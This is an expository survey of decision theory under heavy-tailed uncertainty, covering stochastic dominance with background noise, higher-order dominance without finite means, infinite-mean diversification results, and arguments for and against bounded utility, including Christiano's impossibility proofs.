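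The same method gives the smallest probability at which a long shot dominates a sure thing. Suppose one option saves one life for certain, and the other saves an astronomical number a with probability p and otherwise saves nobody. The long shot dominates if, for every x, the chance that the background lies between x − 1 and x is at most p times the chance that it lies between x − a and x. When a is enormous, the second chance is almost the same as the chance that the background is below x. So p must be at least the chance that the background is within 1 of x, given that it is below x. For Laplace noise with scale ρ, that conditional chance is 1 − e^(−1/ρ) for every x below the centre and smaller above it, so the threshold is about 1/ρ.

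With a scale of 166.9, the long shot needs a probability of about 0.006. For both Laplace and Cauchy noise, the threshold is about 1.4 divided by the interquartile range, close to Tarsney's rule of thumb of the sure payoff divided by that range. If the range is a billion lives and the sure option saves 10, a long shot needs a probability of around 1 in 100 million. The threshold is almost the same whether the prize is infinite or 10⁵² lives, Bostrom's estimate of how many the future could hold.

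Background uncertainty also raises the highest price at which an agent must play the St Petersburg game. Laplace noise of scale 166.9 raises it from 2 to about 7.7, and wider noise raises it further. Tarsney does a similar calculation for Pascal's Wager and finds that, with noise of scale 1,000, an agent must give up slightly more than 10 units for a 1% chance of infinite value.

Background uncertainty rules out many of the reckless and timid choices that dominance theory seemed to permit. Even the small Laplace background makes a 99% chance of saving 1,000 lives dominate saving 10 for sure. It also makes saving 1,000 for sure dominate a 1% chance of saving 1,001.

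### How uncertain an agent should be

These results matter only if real agents have backgrounds with large tails and a wide spread. Tarsney offers three arguments for the tails.

First, thin tails would require an agent to draw absurdly fine distinctions between hypotheses. If the density fell faster and faster, the agent would eventually have to consider a total value between −1,000,000,000,000 and −1,000,000,000,001 vastly more probable than one a single unit lower. Our evidence doesn't support such a large difference in probability.

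Another argument comes from the size of the universe, which has no known upper limit. Tarsney uses a prior that Vardanyan and colleagues proposed in 2009. Assuming the universe is finite, this prior treats every value of its curvature parameter between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The radius of a finite universe is inversely proportional to the square root of this parameter, and its volume V is proportional to the cube of the radius. The density for V is therefore proportional to V^(−5/3), and the chance of exceeding a given volume falls like V^(−2/3). For example, the chance of exceeding eight times a given volume is a quarter of the chance of exceeding that volume. Observations can't change this tail much, because they can't tell very slight curvatures apart.

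An exponent of 2/3 is low enough to make the mean volume infinite. If the number of beings grows with volume, and their average welfare could be positive or negative, total welfare has heavy tails in both directions and no expectation. An altruist who accepts this prior therefore can't rank even everyday options by expected total welfare.

The last argument needs the fewest assumptions. An agent unsure which of several distributions is right should average them, and far enough into the tails, the distribution with the heaviest tail accounts for nearly all of the average. So any positive credence in a large-tailed distribution gives the average large tails.

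If the background spread is large, this argument isn't seriously weakened when the density falls steeply before the heavy tail takes over. Suppose the background is a bell curve with a standard deviation of a billion lives, mixed with a one-in-a-million weight on a Cauchy distribution of the same scale. To dominate saving one life for sure, a long shot then needs a probability of about 5 in a billion, compared with 1 in a billion for Laplace noise of that scale.

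The case for a wide spread is easier to make. About 100 billion humans have ever lived, and Tarsney suggests that the number of vertebrates is above 10²¹. We don't know whether their lives have been good or bad on average, and we know even less about life elsewhere. The outcomes of other people's choices add uncertainty, which grows with the square root of the number of choices if the outcomes are independent. Tarsney concludes that the interquartile range must be at least around a billion lives.

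This conclusion is less secure for people who don't care about the whole world. Tarsney argues that even someone who cares only about their family or village is very uncertain about how that group will fare, compared with the stakes of most everyday choices. That seems right for small choices. But when the stakes are large compared with the background uncertainty, as in a decision about a dangerous operation, dominance again leaves the choice mostly open.

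### When the background is infinite, or not independent

The calculations assume that the total payoff is the simple payoff plus the background payoff. This is true if value is total welfare, but not if it is average welfare, because the effect of adding a happy life then depends on how many other lives there are and how good they are.

Additivity is compatible with risk aversion, however. An agent's utility can be any increasing function of the total, and dominance will still apply. If someone cares only about lifetime income and is unsure enough about their income from other sources, they must rank their options roughly by expected dollars, however risk-averse they are. Tarsney therefore suggests that even people who accept the standard axioms can supplement their theory with these results.

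Independence is harder to defend. A commenter on *Layman’s Summary of Resolving Pascallian Decision Problems with Stochastic Dominance* gives a simple case where it fails. A coin toss determines the welfare of two people, and the agent can affect only one of them.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First person under option 1 | 1 | 0 |
| First person under option 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second person under either option | 1 | 0 |
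| Total under option 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total under option 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

Option 1 dominates for the first person alone, and the choice makes no difference to the second person. Yet neither option dominates in total welfare, so the theory permits option 2. If a separate coin determined the second person's welfare, option 1 would also dominate in total welfare.

Real backgrounds probably contain correlations like this. For example, if insects are conscious, a project to help them does more good, and the amount of value elsewhere is also very different. This is harmless if one option dominates given each hypothesis about consciousness. That option then dominates overall too, because its overall chance of reaching any level of value is an average of its chances under those hypotheses. But when different options are better under different hypotheses, as they would be if the alternative were a project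 to help people, neither theorem applies to the choice as a whole.

An infinite universe would be a more basic problem, since adding or removing a few lives would not change an infinite total. Dominance can still help an agent who gives some probability to a finite universe. In one of Tarsney's examples, the world has infinite positive value with probability 0.45, infinite negative value with probability 0.45, and otherwise a finite value of 10 or 11, depending on the agent's choice. Both options have undefined expectations, but the option with 11 dominates. More generally, an agent who can't change the probabilities of the infinite outcomes can compare options as though the world were finite.

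An agent that is certain the universe is infinite needs some way of comparing infinite worlds before dominance can be useful. Tarsney assumes that the correct theory of value provides one, but acknowledges that there is no agreement on what it is. It remains open whether background uncertainty would have the same effect under such a theory.

### Whether distant facts should matter

Even if all the assumptions hold, it is odd that a person's duty to take a risk could depend on how unsure they are about beings in distant galaxies whom they can never affect. Tarsney tries to make this less odd with a story about Methuselah, the only sentient being who will ever exist. Methuselah can have 100 more years of happy life for sure, or a 10% chance of 1,500 years. Tarsney thinks either option is permissible because this is the only choice Methuselah will ever make.

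Methuselah now also has a box that will generate a random number after he chooses, drawn from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 10,000 (a Cauchy distribution in the 2019 version). The box adds that many happy years to his life, or unhappy years if the number is negative. Choosing the 100 years now gives him only a 50% chance of ending up with at least 100 happy years, while the gamble gives him about 50.2%. The gamble also gives him a better chance of reaching every other level, so he no longer has a reason to prefer the 100 years.

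A utilitarian should not care whether the extra years go to Methuselah or to strangers in another galaxy. Tarsney extends the argument to people with other moral views, because they can also ask which option is more likely to reach any given level of choiceworthiness.

The story becomes more troubling if Methuselah can open the box first. Dominance theory forbids him to take the 100 years before he reads the number, but permits it afterwards, whatever the number is. However, the gamble he must take beforehand would still be permitted afterwards, so the theory never requires a choice that he knows would be forbidden once he had read the number.

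The commenter who devised the coin example objects that this undermines one of utilitarianism's main attractions, that we can ignore whatever our actions don't affect. What we ought to do now could depend on how well off we think the ancient Egyptians were. This is a real drawback, but expected utility often has it too. If utility is a curved function of total value, adding the same background to two options can change which is better, just as a person's willingness to gamble can depend on their wealth. Dominance is more stable in one respect, since adding independent noise can create a ranking but never removes or reverses one.

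An agent could avoid this dependence on the background by caring only about the difference it makes rather than the total. The background would then be irrelevant, and dominance would lose the extra rankings that background uncertainty makes possible.

Another commenter raises what seems a more serious objection, that a decision theory should give sensible answers even without background uncertainty. Suppose the choice is between a sure loss of 10 and a coin toss that loses 10²⁰ on heads and nothing on tails. Laplace noise with a scale of only 15 is enough to make the sure loss dominate. But if an agent knew exactly how much value the rest of the world contained, dominance theory would permit the toss. Tarsney's claim that either choice is reasonable without noise is plausible for Methuselah's 100 years, but much harder to accept here.

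## Higher-order dominance when means do not exist

Without background uncertainty, first-order dominance lets an agent toss a coin that loses 10²⁰ on heads rather than accept a sure loss of 10. Second-order dominance forbids the toss, because it assumes a little more about the agent's attitude to risk. But it compares averages, which may not exist for heavy-tailed distributions.

### Comparing shortfalls

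If an outcome X is below a threshold t, its *shortfall* is t − X, and otherwise its shortfall is zero. The usual notation is (t − X)₊. Prospect A *second-order stochastically dominates* prospect B if A's expected shortfall is no larger than B's at every threshold, and smaller at some threshold. If F(u) is the chance that X is at most u, then

E[(t − X)₊] = ∫ F(u) du, taken from −∞ to t.

This is because the shortfall is the length of the interval from X up to t, and F(u) is the chance that the level u lies in that interval. In the coin example, the expected shortfall at the threshold 0 is 10 for the sure loss and 5 × 10¹⁹ for the toss. The sure loss also has the smaller expected shortfall at every other threshold above −10²⁰.

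If prospect A second-order dominates prospect B, then A is at least as good as B for every agent that prefers more value to less and isn't risk-seeking. Such an agent has an increasing, concave utility function, so each extra unit of value adds no more utility than the last. We can build any such function from ramps that rise in a straight line up to some threshold t and are flat after that. The expectation of a ramp is t minus the expected shortfall below t, so A dominates B when A has at least as high a mean as B after we cap both at t, for every t.

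A straight line counts as concave, so the group includes agents that maximize expected value. The rule forbids choosing a 1% chance of saving 1,001 lives over saving 1,000 for sure, but it permits choosing to save 10 for sure over a 99% chance of saving 1,000.

It also barely constrains choices about the St Petersburg game. If we cap the prizes at 2ᵏ, the mean is k + 1, since each of the first k prizes adds 1 and the remaining 1/2ᵏ chance of winning the cap adds another 1. A sure 100 therefore has the higher capped mean until the cap reaches 2⁹⁹, or about 6 × 10²⁹, and the game has the higher one after that, so neither dominates. The same is true of any sure amount above 2, so an agent may still pay a million to play.

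### Higher orders need thinner lower tails

Third-order dominance compares expected squared shortfalls, and order n compares expected shortfalls raised to the power n − 1. This is equivalent to comparing the distribution functions after integrating them n − 1 times. As Mao, Wang and Zhao explain in *Characterizing Fractional Degree Stochastic Dominance by Invariance Laws*, order n applies to agents with utility functions whose first n derivatives alternate in sign, starting with a positive one.

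Each order of dominance has to hold for a smaller class of utility functions than the one before, so it can rank more pairs of gambles. Suppose one gamble wins 3 with probability 1/4 and otherwise loses 1, while another loses 3 with probability 1/4 and otherwise wins 1. Both have mean 0 and variance 3, and neither second-order dominates the other. But the first third-order dominates the second because its losses are less extreme.

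The price of a higher order is a stricter condition on the lower tail. Suppose the chance of falling below −x shrinks like 1/xᵃ.

| Order | Compared at each threshold t | Finite when a is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | chance of falling below t | any positive number |
| 2 | E[(t − X)₊] | above 1 |
| 3 | E[((t − X)₊)²] | above 2 |
| n | E[((t − X)₊)ⁿ⁻¹] | above n − 1 |

The St Petersburg game never pays less than 2, so its expected shortfalls are finite at every order, regardless of its upper tail. But no order of dominance ranks it against a sure 100. Even infinite-order dominance doesn't, which *On the analyticity of the value function in optimal investment* (2020) defines for non-negative outcomes X by comparing the averages of e^(−zX) for every positive z. Agents whose risk aversion z is below roughly 1/2¹⁰⁰ are nearly risk-neutral and prefer the game, while more cautious agents prefer the sure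 100.

A Cauchy prospect has a lower-tail exponent of exactly 1, so its expected shortfall is infinite at every threshold. Any prospect with a finite expected shortfall therefore second-order dominates it, even a sure loss of a million. Adding 1 to every payoff of a Cauchy prospect makes it better by first-order dominance, but second-order dominance can't rank the two versions because both have infinite expected shortfalls. For the same reason, second-order dominance can't rank any options if every one of them includes a one-in-a-billion chance of a Cauchy gamble.

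Statisticians run into the same trouble with *convex order*, which compares how spread out two distributions are by averaging convex functions of the outcome. Côté and Wang (2025), in *On convex order and supermodular order without finite mean*, point out that textbooks use two definitions, one that counts infinite averages and one that ignores them. The definitions agree when means are finite but can differ otherwise, and the one that ignores infinite averages isn't transitive. Even under the definition that counts them, a Cauchy variable and its double each rank as at least as spread out as the other.

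The way riskier prospects can be built from safer ones explains why a Cauchy prospect counts as riskier than everything else. With finite means, Y is riskier than X in convex order exactly when we can produce Y by adding noise to X that averages zero whatever value X takes. *Martingale representations without finite or well-defined mean* (Côté, Hu and Wang, 2026) extends this theorem to all distributions by taking the average conditional on more information than X alone. We can then produce a Cauchy prospect from a sure million, for example, by sorting its outcomes into groups that each average a million. This is possible because both tails contribute an infinite amount, so neither the gains nor the losses run out. The same method works for a sure loss of a million.

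### Integrating the difference instead

We can avoid some of these infinities by subtracting before we integrate. Let

D(t) = ∫ (F_B(u) − F_A(u)) du, taken from −∞ to t,

and say that A dominates B if D(t) is never negative and is positive somewhere. When the expected shortfalls are finite, D(t) is B's minus A's, so this is ordinary second-order dominance. But D(t) can be finite when both shortfalls are infinite.

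Suppose B is a Cauchy prospect and A is the same prospect plus 1. Then F_B(u) − F_A(u) is the chance that B falls between u − 1 and u. The integral of this chance over all u is 1, so D(t), the integral up to t, rises from 0 towards 1 and A dominates B.

The repair also ranks pairs that first-order dominance can't. Suppose A is a Cauchy background, and B is the same background plus an independent fair toss that wins or loses 1. If F is the distribution function of the background, D(t) is half the area under F from t to t + 1, minus half the area from t − 1 to t. This is positive because F is increasing, so an agent that isn't risk-seeking should avoid the toss. More generally, if one finite-mean payoff second-order dominates another, it still dominates by this test after we add any independent background to both, because the new D(t) is an average of values of the old D.

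The repair fails when the lower tails differ too much. If A is a Cauchy prospect minus a million and B is double the same Cauchy prospect, B has about twice A's chance of an extremely bad outcome, and D(t) is plus infinity for every t. If we count this as dominance, the agent must pay a million, or any other sum, to avoid doubling its Cauchy risk. It seems better to apply the test only when the integral converges and leave other pairs unranked. The resulting ranking is still transitive, because D for A and C equals D for A and B plus D for B and C.

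Pomatto and colleagues integrate the same difference to prove their second-order theorem. If X and Y have equal means and finite variances, and X has the smaller variance, then X + Z second-order dominates Y + Z for some independent noise Z. The total area under D is half the difference in variances, which is positive, so they can again use their lemma for first-order dominance to find noise that smooths out the negative parts.

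Mao and colleagues give a small example. All outcomes within each gamble are equally likely.

| | Without noise | With noise of 0 or 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 2, 7, 8 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 8, 9, 10 |
| Y | 0, 4, 4, 10 | 0, 2, 4, 4, 6, 6, 10, 12 |

For gambles like these, X dominates Y if, for every k, its k worst outcomes sum to at least as much as Y's. This condition fails without noise at k = 2, where X's sum is 3 and Y's is 4, but it holds throughout with noise.

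Pomatto and colleagues apply the theorem to an agent that puts a sure value on every gamble whose moments are all finite. Suppose the agent never prefers a riskier gamble with the same mean, and values the sum of two independent gambles at the sum of their values. They show that it must then value each gamble at its mean minus k times its variance, for some k of at least zero. They also show that if the agent respects first-order dominance, k must be zero, so it values each gamble at its mean. With k = 0.01, for example, the agent would value a 1% chance of 1,000 at 10 − 99 = −89, so it would refuse the gamble as a gift even though it can't lose anything.

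### When spreading losses makes them worse

Second-order dominance usually favours spreading a risk. With infinite means, even first-order dominance can favour the opposite.

Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022) prove in *An unexpected stochastic dominance* that when independent losses follow the same Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1 or less, any weighted average of them is more likely than a single loss to exceed any given level above the minimum. A person who shares such losses with others is therefore worse off than one who keeps their own.

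The proof is short for two independent losses with exponent 1, where each is at least 1 and exceeds x with probability 1/x. If either loss reaches 2x − 1, the average reaches x, because the other loss is at least 1. The chance that at least one reaches 2x − 1 is 1 − (1 − 1/(2x − 1))² = (4x − 3)/(2x − 1)², which is greater than 1/x whenever x is above 1. For example, a single loss has a 10% chance of exceeding 10, and the average of two has a chance of about 11.5%.

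Sharing makes losses smaller but more frequent. When the mean is finite, these two effects can't make the average larger than a single loss at every level, because the average and the single loss have the same mean. Chen and colleagues show that the result then holds only when all the losses are always equal.

*Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that spreading an investment more evenly across independent Pareto gains of this kind is better by first-order dominance. An agent should therefore split its money between such projects whatever its attitude to risk. Expected value can't rank the splits, since they all have infinite means.

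Later work shows that an infinite mean is necessary for this behaviour but not sufficient. *Stochastic dominance for linear combinations of infinite-mean risks* (2025) proves that, apart from constants, only variables with an infinite mean absolute value can show it. Vincent (2025), in *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance*, gives a simple condition for non-negative losses. It compares bearing a fraction θ of a loss for certain with a θ chance of bearing all of it. Pooling is harmful if, for every relevant θ, the certain fraction is at least as likely to exceed any given level. Some infinite-mean losses fail the condition for every θ.

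The St Petersburg game meets this condition only for 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The average of two independent games dominates a single game, but the average of three does not, because a single game has a 25% chance of paying at least 8 and the average of three has a chance of only about 23.8%.

Liu and Mao (2026), in *Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions*, show that the far tail alone doesn't determine whether pooling is always harmful, because two distributions can have the same tail behaviour while pooling is always harmful for only one of them. They also show that, for a broad class of totals that build up from independent random shocks over time, pooling can be harmful at every time horizon only if there are no negative shocks. This limits how far the results apply to an altruist who is unsure whether the total value of the world is positive or negative. When losses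 and gains are symmetric and have tails heavier than Cauchy, averaging tends to spread the distribution out in both directions, so neither option first-order dominates the other.

Convex order still ranks the pooled Pareto loss as less spread out than the single one, while first-order dominance ranks the pooled loss as larger. Côté and Wang explain that both rankings are correct. If the mean loss is infinite, a distribution can deviate further from its mean only by producing smaller losses, which benefits whoever bears them. Côté and Wang suggest that most people would follow first-order dominance in such a case, and it is hard to see why anyone would choose larger losses to reduce spread.

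### Almost and fractional dominance

*Almost dominance* lets one option dominate another despite a small violation. In the first-order version, we plot each option's chance of reaching each level, then divide the area between the curves where A's chance is lower by the total area between them. A almost dominates B if this fraction is below some small limit. If A is a 99% chance of saving 1,000 lives and B saves 10 for sure, the violation is 0.1 and the total area is 980.2, so A almost dominates B for any limit above about 0.0001.

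*Tests for almost stochastic dominance* (2024) defines its first-order index only for variables with finite means. For second order, it assumes equal means and finite second moments, and it suggests trimming the tails as another way to keep the integrals finite. If we apply the first-order test to the St Petersburg game anyway, the game almost dominates every sure amount, because the area between the distribution functions is infinite where the game does better and finite where it does worse. The agent must then pay any price to play, as expected value maximization also requires. For a Cauchy prospect against a sure 0, both areas are infinite, so the fraction of the total area that violates dominance is undefined.

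*Fractional dominance* defines orders between the whole-number ones. Mao and colleagues compare several versions and show that the choice among them depends partly on how the rule should behave when we add an independent risk to the outcomes or multiply them by one. They assume that all outcomes lie in a bounded interval, partly to avoid the St Petersburg paradox, and argue that real quantities can only take finite values. But every prize in the St Petersburg game is also finite, so the argument needs a limit on how large outcomes can be.

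The oldest version, which Peter Fishburn proposed in 1976, can still be used in some cases where means are not finite. At order p (not necessarily a whole number), it raises shortfalls below each threshold to the power p − 1 and compares their expected values. Fishburn defined it for bounded outcomes, but the comparison works whenever these expectations are finite. For a Cauchy prospect, they are finite at any order below 2. To dominate a fair toss between 0 and 1, a sure amount must be at least 1 at order 1, 0.75 at order 1.5 and 0.5 at order 2. If the same independent Cauchy background risk is added to both options, a sure 0.75 still dominates the toss at order 1.5, but ordinary second-order dominance can no longer rank the two.

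## The case for bounding utility

An agent with a bounded utility function can always rank the St Petersburg game against a sure 100, though no order of stochastic dominance ranks them. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, calls a utility function *bounded* if the utility of every option lies between two fixed numbers. Here the utility u(x) can be any increasing function of an outcome's value x, depending on the agent's attitude to risk.

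If u stays between −1 and 1, so does its average over any prospect, however heavy the tails. Every prospect therefore has an expected utility, and the agent can compare any two. If u is also strictly increasing, the agent respects first-order dominance. It then makes every choice that dominance theory requires, with or without background uncertainty, and ranks the pairs that the theory leaves open. The agent also obeys the sure-thing principle, which dominance theory lets an agent violate.

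### How two such functions flatten

The exponential function 1 − exp(−x/k) and the ratio function x/(k + |x|) are two possible utility functions. In both, the positive number k sets the scale at which extra value starts to matter much less.

| Value | Exponential | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| −10k | −22,025 | −0.909 |
| −k | −1.72 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| k | 0.632 | 0.5 |
| 10k | 0.99995 | 0.909 |
| 100k | 1 − 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.990 |
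| 1,000k | 1 − 5 × 10⁻⁴³⁵ | 0.999 |

The exponential utility function is bounded above but not below. This is harmless if value can't be negative, but otherwise expected utility can still fail to rank options. In the Pasadena game, a loss of 2ⁿ/n has probability 1/2ⁿ, and its disutility of roughly exp(2ⁿ/(nk)) grows much faster than 2ⁿ. The game's expected utility is therefore minus infinity, and so is that of the Altadena game, which always pays a dollar more. A Cauchy background makes every option's expected utility minus infinity, and so does a Laplace background if its scale is k or more.

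The ratio function is bounded on both sides. With k = 1,000, the Pasadena game is worth about the same as a sure 0.69 under this function, and the Altadena game about the same as a sure 1.69. The St Petersburg game is worth about 9.6 under the ratio function and about 10.1 under the exponential function. The exponential figure rises to about 20 if k is a million and about 30 if k is a billion.

The exponential function approaches its ceiling much faster than the ratio function. Going from 100k to 1,000k closes about nine-tenths of the ratio function's remaining gap to 1. The same improvement adds practically nothing to the exponential function, which is already extremely close to 1 at 100k.

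### From infinite lotteries to bounds

*VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* points out that an agent can satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms with an unbounded utility function. Problems arise when the agent must also rank lotteries with infinitely many outcomes by expected utility.

Leonard Savage's axioms, which derive both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences, require utility to be bounded. According to Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, Savage had not foreseen this. Peter Fishburn and Savage discovered it later.

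For lotteries, the crucial assumption is *Countable Independence*. Suppose each lottery in one list, finite or infinite, is at least as good as its counterpart in another. If we mix both lists using the same probabilities, the first mixture must be at least as good as the second, and strictly better if any lottery with positive probability is strictly better than its counterpart. The usual independence axiom implies this for finite lists. Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, notes that complete and transitive preferences satisfy both Countable Independence and the *Archimedean axiom*, which says that no prospect is infinitely better than another, if and only if they have a bounded utility function.

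A St Petersburg game with prizes in utility shows why an unbounded function fails. The game is a mixture of its possible prizes, and it is better than each of them. By Countable Independence, replacing every prize with a copy of the game therefore gives a better mixture. But a mixture of copies of the game is just the game, so the game would be better than itself.

### Christiano's impossibility proofs

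The AI researcher Paul Christiano proves a similar result without assuming that the agent has a utility function, or even that its preferences are complete or transitive. The proof has three premises:

- **Antisymmetry.** It is never the case that A is better than B and B is better than A.
- **Unbounded utilities.** There are a baseline outcome X₀ and an endless sequence X₁, X₂, X₃, … such that each Xₙ after the baseline is worse than a fair coin toss between X₀ and Xₙ₊₁. X₀ is also worse than a toss between X₀ and X₁.
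- **Mixing.** If every lottery in one list is worse than its counterpart in another, mixing the first list is worse than mixing the second with the same probabilities.

Saving 0, 1, 3, 7, 15, … lives is such a sequence for someone who counts every life equally. Let L be a lottery over the sequence, and replace each of its outcomes with a better one.

| Outcome of L | Probability | Better replacement |
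|---|---|---|
| X₀ | 1/2 | toss between X₀ and X₁ |
| X₁ | 1/4 | toss between X₀ and X₂ |
| X₂ | 1/8 | toss between X₀ and X₃ |
| and so on | | |

1. By Unbounded utilities, each replacement is better than the original outcome.
2. By Mixing, the new lottery is better than L.
3. Half of every toss goes to X₀, so the new lottery gives X₀ with probability 1/2. It gives X₁ with probability 1/4, X₂ with probability 1/8, and so on, so it is L.
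4. L is therefore better than itself, which contradicts Antisymmetry.

An agent could escape the argument by refusing to compare prospects like L with others. A stronger proof by Christiano rules this out for agents who recognize both unlimited good and unlimited bad. The proof needs Mixing only for comparisons with a fixed outcome. If every lottery in a list is better than a given outcome, then any mixture of those lotteries is also better than that outcome, and the same holds for worse.

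Suppose a lottery pays 1 with probability 1/2, −3 with probability 1/4, 9 with probability 1/8, −27 with probability 1/16, and so on. We can group the payoffs in two ways:

- Pair 1 with −3, 9 with −27, and so on. The gain in each pair is twice as likely as the loss but only a third of its size, so each pair is worse than 0. The whole lottery is then worse than 0.
- Set the 1 aside and pair −3 with 9, −27 with 81, and so on. The loss in each pair is now twice as likely but only a third as large as the gain, so each pair is better than 0. The whole lottery is then better than 0.

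With payoffs of 1, −2, 4, −8 and so on, every pair of consecutive payoffs is exactly as good as 0. Christiano then needs only three premises: a mixture of lotteries as good as 0 is as good as 0, preferences are transitive, and a toss between two unequal prospects falls strictly between them. Pairing the payoffs from the start makes the lottery as good as 0. Setting the first payoff aside and pairing the rest makes it a toss between 1 and something as good as 0, which must be better than 0.

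Another version uses only good outcomes and a weaker form of Mixing, where "at least as good" replaces "better". A lottery M gives X₀ with probability 1/3, X₁ with 2/9, X₂ with 4/27, and so on, each two-thirds as likely as the last. Downgrading X₁ to X₀, and then tosses between X₀ and Xₙ₊₁ to Xₙ, can turn M into a lottery N that gives X₀ with probability 1/9, X₁ with 8/27, X₂ with 16/81, and so on. So M must be at least as good as N. But M is also equivalent to a 1/4 chance of X₀ and a 3/4 chance of N, and N is better than X₀, so M should be worse than N.

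Dominance theory avoids all these contradictions by dropping the premise of unbounded utilities. It keeps Mixing, because if each part of one mixture dominates its counterpart, the whole mixture does too. More value is always better, but the agent need not prefer a coin toss between 0 and 3 to a sure 1. Background uncertainty can require the agent to prefer such tosses when the sure amount is small compared with the background's spread, but not at every scale.

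### The sure-thing principle with infinitely many cases

In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) defend principles about infinite mixtures with a story about Lin, who values money linearly and has a St Petersburg ticket. Someone across town offers to swap it for a ticket to a separate St Petersburg game and add $100. The trip costs only $50, so Lin goes. On the doorstep, she learns that the other ticket has won $16. Her own unplayed ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum, including the $116 she would get from the swap, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer.

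Lin would have done the same whatever the other ticket had won. Her preferences violate the *Countable Sure Thing Principle*: if one option is at least as good as another given each possible answer to some question, even a question with infinitely many answers, it is at least as good overall, and it is strictly better overall if it is also strictly better given some answer. Lin prefers the first ticket given any result of the second game, and the second ticket given any result of the first game. To satisfy the principle, she would have to prefer each ticket to the other, which is impossible.

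Russell and Isaacs argue that the usual reasons for the finite principle also apply when a question has infinitely many possible answers. An agent shouldn't end up with a worse plan just because it received information, or pay to avoid learning something relevant. It should also follow the advice of a friend who shares its goals and initial beliefs but knows more. None of these reasons seems to depend on the number of possible answers being finite. The argument is therefore strong against anyone who defends expected utility on these grounds, but it has no force against someone who already rejects the finite principle.

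The argument doesn't quite establish that utility must be bounded, because it allows some things to be infinitely better than others. Suppose someone prefers any increase in the chance of visiting an aquarium, however small, to any increase in the chance of visiting a park, and considers the park only to break ties. These preferences satisfy the countable principle, but no real-valued utility function represents them. Russell and Isaacs show that an agent can have many ranks of value, with bounded utility within each, but not an endless ascending series of ranks. An ordinary bounded function also requires the Archimedean axiom, which they think is mainly a mathematical convenience. Someone who doesn't want tiny probabilities to determine their choices has a better reason to add it, since the aquarium lover would give up a guaranteed trip to the park for a one-in-a-trillion chance of visiting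 the aquarium.

Unbounded utility also casts doubt on the idea that prospects with the same probabilities of the same payoffs are equally good. In *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane extend Bruno de Finetti's theory of coherent valuation to unbounded quantities and show that coherence rules out indifference between some versions of the St Petersburg game that have identical distributions.

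This can happen with the three linked St Petersburg games, X, Y and Z, that Lauwers and Vallentyne use. The games have the same distribution, but the average of X and Y is always 1 more than Z. The differences X − Z and Y − Z therefore always add up to 2, so they can't both be worth 0. The main argument for dominance theory assumes that games with the same distribution are equally good. An agent with unbounded utility may have to choose between that assumption and adding up the values of differences. With bounded utility, there is no conflict because the three games have the same finite expected utility.

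### Keeping unbounded utility

One reply is to restrict the prospects the agent has to rank. Wakker thinks the real problem with Savage's axioms is that they require the agent to rank *all* acts, including those with infinite or undefined expectations. His theorem allows unbounded utility by dropping that requirement. It assumes, among other things, that every act under consideration is exactly as good as some act with finitely many outcomes. This excludes the St Petersburg game but allows normal distributions and many others with unlimited tails.

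It is natural to consider only prospects with finite expected utility, because expected utility stays finite when we mix finitely many such prospects or learn that an event of positive probability has occurred. Only infinite mixtures can make it diverge. Christiano's lottery L is such a mixture, so the restriction excludes it and the proof can't begin. On this view, unbounded utility is acceptable as long as extreme outcomes are unlikely enough to keep expected utility finite.

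But an agent can't simply decide that they are. De Blanc's theorem and Tarsney's prior for the size of the universe suggest that reasonable beliefs may already give every option an infinite or undefined expectation. We could lower the probability of each hypothesis according to how much is at stake if it is true, but beliefs shouldn't depend on values in this way. Two people with the same evidence could then disagree about the size of the universe because only one of them cares about distant strangers.

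Allowing only finitely many outcomes doesn't solve the problem either. If there are finitely many possible outcomes in total, one of them is best and utility is bounded, though the bound may be too high to matter in practice. Alternatively, each decision could have finitely many outcomes while the number of possible decisions is infinite. Christiano asks how parents should then evaluate a choice that affects how their child will make all of those decisions.

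The other reply is to accept the sure-thing principle only for finitely many cases. This restriction has some independent support, since the countable version implies that an unplayed St Petersburg game is better than itself. Defenders of the countable version respond by rejecting the preferences, but one could equally reject that version of the principle.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) argue that when infinity is involved, rationality doesn't always require an agent to avoid dominated plans. Russell and Isaacs reply that this is convincing when every available plan is dominated by another, but that Lin had an undominated plan, which was to stay at home.

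Russell and Isaacs are not sure of their conclusion. They discuss a Methuselah who would give up a sure dollar for any chance of living longer, however small, provided the extension was long enough. These preferences seem perfectly reasonable, and they find cases about saving large numbers of people even more persuasive. But if no finite lifespan is infinitely better than a dollar, Methuselah's utility must be unbounded. They conclude that it is reasonable to be suspicious of the countable principles.

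### What a bound costs

To use the exponential function, someone has to choose k. Suppose an agent can either save one life for sure or take a long shot at saving a vast number. With this function, it can take the long shot only if the probability of success is above 1 − e^(−1/k), or about 1/k, no matter how many lives it could save. Dominance theory has the same threshold for a Laplace background, with the background's scale ρ in place of k. But evidence about the rest of the world determines ρ, and nothing similar determines k. Below the threshold, dominance theory also permits either option, while bounded utility requires the agent to refuse the long shot. If k is a million lives, the agent must save one person rather than take a one-in-a-billion chance of saving humanity's whole future. If k is a trillion, it must take the chance, provided the future is large enough.

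At large values, the agent becomes almost indifferent between outcomes that seem very different. With the ratio function and k at a billion lives, going from a trillion lives to a quadrillion adds about as much utility as going from zero to a million. The agent would take a sure trillion over a 99.8% chance of a quadrillion, an example of what philosophers call timidity. The exponential function is far more extreme, since the same improvement adds less utility than any noticeable fraction of a single life.

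Vann McGee, whom Russell and Isaacs quote, makes a similar objection about a person's own future. If utility is bounded, a person should give up a thousand years of complete happiness for a Snickers bar today, provided the happiness would start far enough in the future. This assumes that the bar adds the same utility whatever the future holds. Baker cites Bradley Monton's moral version, in which we can always imagine more orphans who would benefit from a decision, and each added orphan's welfare matters as much as that of the others.

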